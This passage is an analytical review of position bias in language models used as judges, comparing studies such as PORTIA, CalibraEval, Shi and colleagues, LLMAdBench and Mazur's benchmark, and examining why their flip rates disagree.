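*Split and Merge*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, introduced PORTIA, a system that cuts each answer into three parts at sentence boundaries and interleaves them. The judge reads the first part of both answers, then the second part of both, then the third. PORTIA starts with parts of similar length and runs the judge in both orders. If the verdicts differ, it searches for the cuts that give matching parts the most words in common and runs the judge again. If the verdicts still differ, it returns no verdict.

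The researchers tested six judges on eight pairs of models. The table shows consistency before and after PORTIA for three of the judges.

| Judge | Naming a winner | Scoring both answers | One rating for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% → 97.0% | 92.8% → 98.0% | 61.5% → 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 54.8% | 78.9% → 98.6% |
| Claude 2 | 28.3% → 83.3% | 47.3% → 65.2% | 50.6% → 94.8% |

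Some of the improvement may come from asking twice. A judge that chose between two answers at random would be consistent 50% of the time on the first attempt and 75% after a second. That can't explain all of Claude 2's gain when naming a winner, but it makes the smaller gains harder to interpret.

PORTIA also raised agreement with the five human experts on 80 pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Agreement rose from 60.0% to 65.0% with GPT-4 as the judge, from 55.0% to 63.8% with GPT-3.5 and from 6.3% to 47.5% with Claude 2. The paper compares the 65.0% for GPT-4 with a lower 62.5% for MEC and BPC. But 62.5% matches the figure Wang and colleagues published for Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT, with different annotators, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

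CalibraEval corrects the judge's probabilities without changing the prompt or using human-labeled data. It collects the probability the judge gives label "A" in three versions of each pair: the original, one with the positions swapped, and one with the labels swapped. It then fits a curve that converts each observed probability into a corrected one. The corrected probability of "A" should stay the same when the answers switch positions but keep their labels. When the labels are swapped instead, the corrected probabilities of "A" before and after the swap should add up to 1. A curve that turned every probability into 50% would meet both conditions, so the method adds a term to prevent this.

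Averaged over three benchmarks, CalibraEval raised the kappa for self-agreement from 40.7 to 45.8 for ChatGPT and from 31.1 to 39.2 for Llama-3-8B. ChatGPT's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. These gains are modest partly because the curve adjusts probabilities without changing their order. It can therefore correct a general preference for "A", but not one that differs from pair to pair.

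The method raised GPT-4o's kappa only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.5. GPT-4o was already much more consistent than ChatGPT, so the method had less bias to remove. But GPT-4o's kappa was still well short of perfect agreement, so some of its verdicts continued to change when the answers were swapped.

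## How often do newer judges change their verdict, and why do studies disagree?

Shi and colleagues published their study of position bias in December 2025, but the 15 judges they tested date from 2023 and 2024. The judges gave more than 150,000 verdicts on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, they compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared the work of ten models with a human's. The table shows six of the judges. Preference fairness is negative when a judge favours the first answer shown and positive when it favours the last.

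| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

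Of the 15 judges tested on MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent, but they still changed their verdicts on about 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the least consistent, changing their verdicts on about 43%.

A judge's preference for the first or last answer on MT-Bench was a poor guide to its preference on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench but clearly favored the last-shown answer on DevBench. GPT-4 also had almost none on MT-Bench but leaned towards the first-shown answer on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of DevBench pairs when the answers were swapped, more than chance can explain, and almost all of those changes favored the last-shown answer.

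Random variation explains some flips, but not most of them in most judges. In the repeated runs by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o's repetition stability on MT-Bench rounded to 1.00, so its 24% flip rate is almost entirely due to position. The reasoning model o1-mini flipped just as often, but its stability was 0.90, which means two identical runs would disagree about 20% of the time. Most of its flips may therefore be noise.

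Consistency rose with the quality gap between the answers for each judge and on both benchmarks, but part of this relationship comes from how the gap was measured. Shi and colleagues calculated it as the distance of a model's win rate from 50% and counted each flip as half a win, so flips pull the win rate towards 50%. If a judge is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the measured gap can't exceed 20 points, however different the answers are. But the finding is also supported by a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4's flips almost disappeared when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

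The length of the questions, answers and prompts mattered little. Answer length helped slightly to predict which position a judge favored, but not how often its verdict changed.

### From almost no bias to flips on two pairs in three

The results from 2026 are much further apart. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, reports position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 of their 21 judges and found a mean of 9.9% on MT-Bench. On *LLMAdBench*, the mean for eight judges was 31.4%.

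The highest rates come from the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which Lech Mazur (2026) announced in April. Its judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. At launch, the median judge flipped on 45% of decisive pairs. In a later version with 193 story pairs and 36 models, the median was 41.3%. Claude Fable 5 flipped on 27.3%, and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning flipped on 66.3%.

| Source | What the judges compared | Ties | Result |
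|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Two identical answers | Allowed | Net lean of at most 0.04 |
| Norman and colleagues | Different models' answers to MT-Bench questions | Allowed | Mean flip rate of 9.9% |
| *LLMAdBench* | One answer with an advertisement in two different places | Allowed | Mean flip rate of 31.4% |
| Mazur | Two lightly edited versions of one story | Only decisive pairs count | Median flip rate of 41.3% |

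The choice of judges can't explain this spread, because the same judges appear in several of the studies. Three of them have flip rates from both Norman and colleagues and *LLMAdBench*:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict about eight times as often on the advertisements as on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 was the least consistent of the three judges on MT-Bench but the most consistent on the advertisements. On Mazur's stories, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on about two pairs in three.

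Norman and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, while the 66.3% figure comes from a run at a high reasoning setting. The two tests also used different pairs, so we can't tell from these figures whether reasoning made the bias worse. Still, verdicts can be unstable even at a high reasoning setting.

### Why identical answers are a poor test

Soumik's figure is the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. The judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluated 50 pairs of identical answers and could call a tie. A figure of 0.04 means one slot won two more times than the other.

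The judges of 2023 would also have passed Soumik's test, which uses identical answers. Zheng and colleagues noted that their judges always called a tie on such pairs, yet Claude-v1 changed its verdict on most pairs when the answers were merely similar and their order was swapped. A judge can recognize identical texts and still be biased when comparing different ones. The test therefore does little to support Soumik's suggestion that better instruction tuning has reduced position bias since the earlier studies.

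Another result in the same paper suggests that some bias remained. Soumik had the judges compare 400 pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and applied the tie rule, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points over a single run. The rule only changes a verdict when the two orders disagree, so the gain implies that they disagreed on at least about 19 of the 400 pairs. Some of these disagreements may be random variation, but Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict on 12.2% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, while its repeated runs almost always agreed.

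### Close pairs, and judges that can't tell the answers apart

The flip rates in the table of studies rise as the answers become more alike, except when they are identical. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ clearly in quality. But the advertising pairs contain the same answer and advertisement, and Mazur's story pairs differ only by light edits.

How close a pair is also depends on the judge. JudgeBench, the other benchmark for which Norman and colleagues report flip rates, has 350 items on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. The mean flip rate there was 17.3%, but the judges fell far apart:

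| Judge | Agreement with correct labels on JudgeBench (Cohen's kappa) | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.325 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.289 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 7.7% | 25.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify the correct answer, so pairs with one right and one wrong answer were easy for them to judge. The weaker judges often couldn't identify it, and their verdicts were then close to guesses. The flip rate, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, therefore partly measures how good the judge is at the task.

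The two strongest judges may have had no position bias worth correcting on these benchmarks. The repeatability that Norman and colleagues report implies that two identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6 would disagree on roughly 4% of MT-Bench items and 3% of JudgeBench items, and swapping the answers changed its verdict no more often than that. Swapping changed Qwen 3 8B's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench items. Noise would account for changes on only about 1% of items, so nearly all of the 18.9% is an effect of position.

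How often a judge flips also depends on the question it is asked. In *LLMAdBench*, judges answered six questions about each pair in a single response. When the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label, GPT-5.4 flipped on 12.7% of pairs when asked which version read more naturally, but on 51.6% when asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click. Across the eight judges, the mean flip rate for labeled advertisements was 22.0% when asked which one was easier to notice and 41.7% on the click question. An advertisement at the top of an answer is plainly easier to notice, but a language model has little basis for predicting what it would click.

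Studies can get different results even with the same judge and benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 20% of MT-Bench pairs in Shi and colleagues' study and on 7.7% in Norman and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues paired every model with Vicuna-13B and ran the judge at temperature 1, which adds randomness. Norman and colleagues used pairs that human experts had judged, and ran the judge at temperature 0. Ties may also explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues state in their main text that MT-Bench judges had to pick a winner, but in an appendix that the judges could call a tie.

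### Ties and measures

*LLMAdBench* counts any changed verdict as a flip, including a win that becomes a tie. Its prompt tells the judge to choose a tie when uncertain, but the judges chose ties at very different rates. When asked which version kept the unlabeled answer more helpful, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a tie 91% of the time and flipped on 12.3% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 chose a tie 3% of the time and flipped on 26.0%. Mistral Large 3 chose a tie on about half the pairs and flipped most often, on 44.6%, perhaps because its verdicts could more easily change between a tie and a win.

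Mazur's rate covers only decisive pairs, which presumably excludes those where the judge called a tie. Excluding ties can raise the rate considerably. If a judge flips between two winners on 24 of 100 pairs, picks the same winner on 36 and calls a tie in both orders on 40, its flip rate is 24% of all pairs but 40% of the decisive ones.

A judge choosing at random would flip its verdict on 50% of decisive pairs, so the median flip rate of 41.3% doesn't by itself show position bias. A judge with only a faint preference between two near-identical stories would flip nearly half the time by chance. GPT-5.4's rate of 66.3% is well above 50% and does point to position bias. Claude Fable 5's rate was 27.3%, so it usually chose the same version in both orders, even though the versions differed little.

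On the overall-preference question in *LLMAdBench*, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 13.1% of pairs with labeled advertisements and 23.3% with unlabeled ones, even though its non-tie verdicts were almost evenly split, with 49% for the first-shown version. Of the other seven judges, six leaned towards the last-shown version and Llama 4 Maverick towards the first. The human annotators picked the first-shown version 51% of the time.

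Norman and colleagues' position-bias scores are hard to reconcile with their flip rates. They single out Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as highly repeatable but badly biased, with scores of 0.192 and 0.125. Without ties, Qwen's score would require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, about twice the 18.9% they report for it on the same benchmark. One possible explanation is that they left ties in the denominator. A judge that favored neither slot but called ties on 20% of pairs would then pick the first slot 40% of the time and score 0.10. For Qwen, the flip rates are better evidence of bias than the score.

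Position bias can also vary with the kind of text being judged. Norman and colleagues scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but the model strongly favored the answer shown last on the text summaries in *BayesJudge*.

### Do flips on close pairs matter?

A flip rate counts every changed verdict equally, even though a flip matters little when the two answers are about equally good. A flip is worse when one answer is clearly better, because it means the judge preferred the inferior answer in one of the two orders.

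Brocai and Becker (2026) tested whether the difference matters for rankings. In their data, flips were concentrated on close pairs. The accuracy of a judge's rankings correlated with its consistency on far-apart pairs (0.897), but the correlation with its consistency on all pairs was lower (0.559) and not statistically significant. On this evidence, a high flip rate on near-identical texts is weak evidence of how well a judge can rank texts of varied quality.

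The evidence is thin, however. Brocai and Becker used small judges and school texts, and had only 12 data points. At that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 0.559 for all pairs fell just short. The approximate 95% confidence intervals also overlap, from 0.67 to 0.97 for far-apart pairs and from −0.02 to 0.86 for all pairs. Consistency on all pairs may still be a useful guide to a judge's accuracy.

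Brocai and Becker also concede that close pairs matter more when the models being compared are strong. Two strong models may both answer most questions well, so few pairs of answers differ clearly in quality, and the ranking then depends on the close pairs, where judges change their verdict most often.
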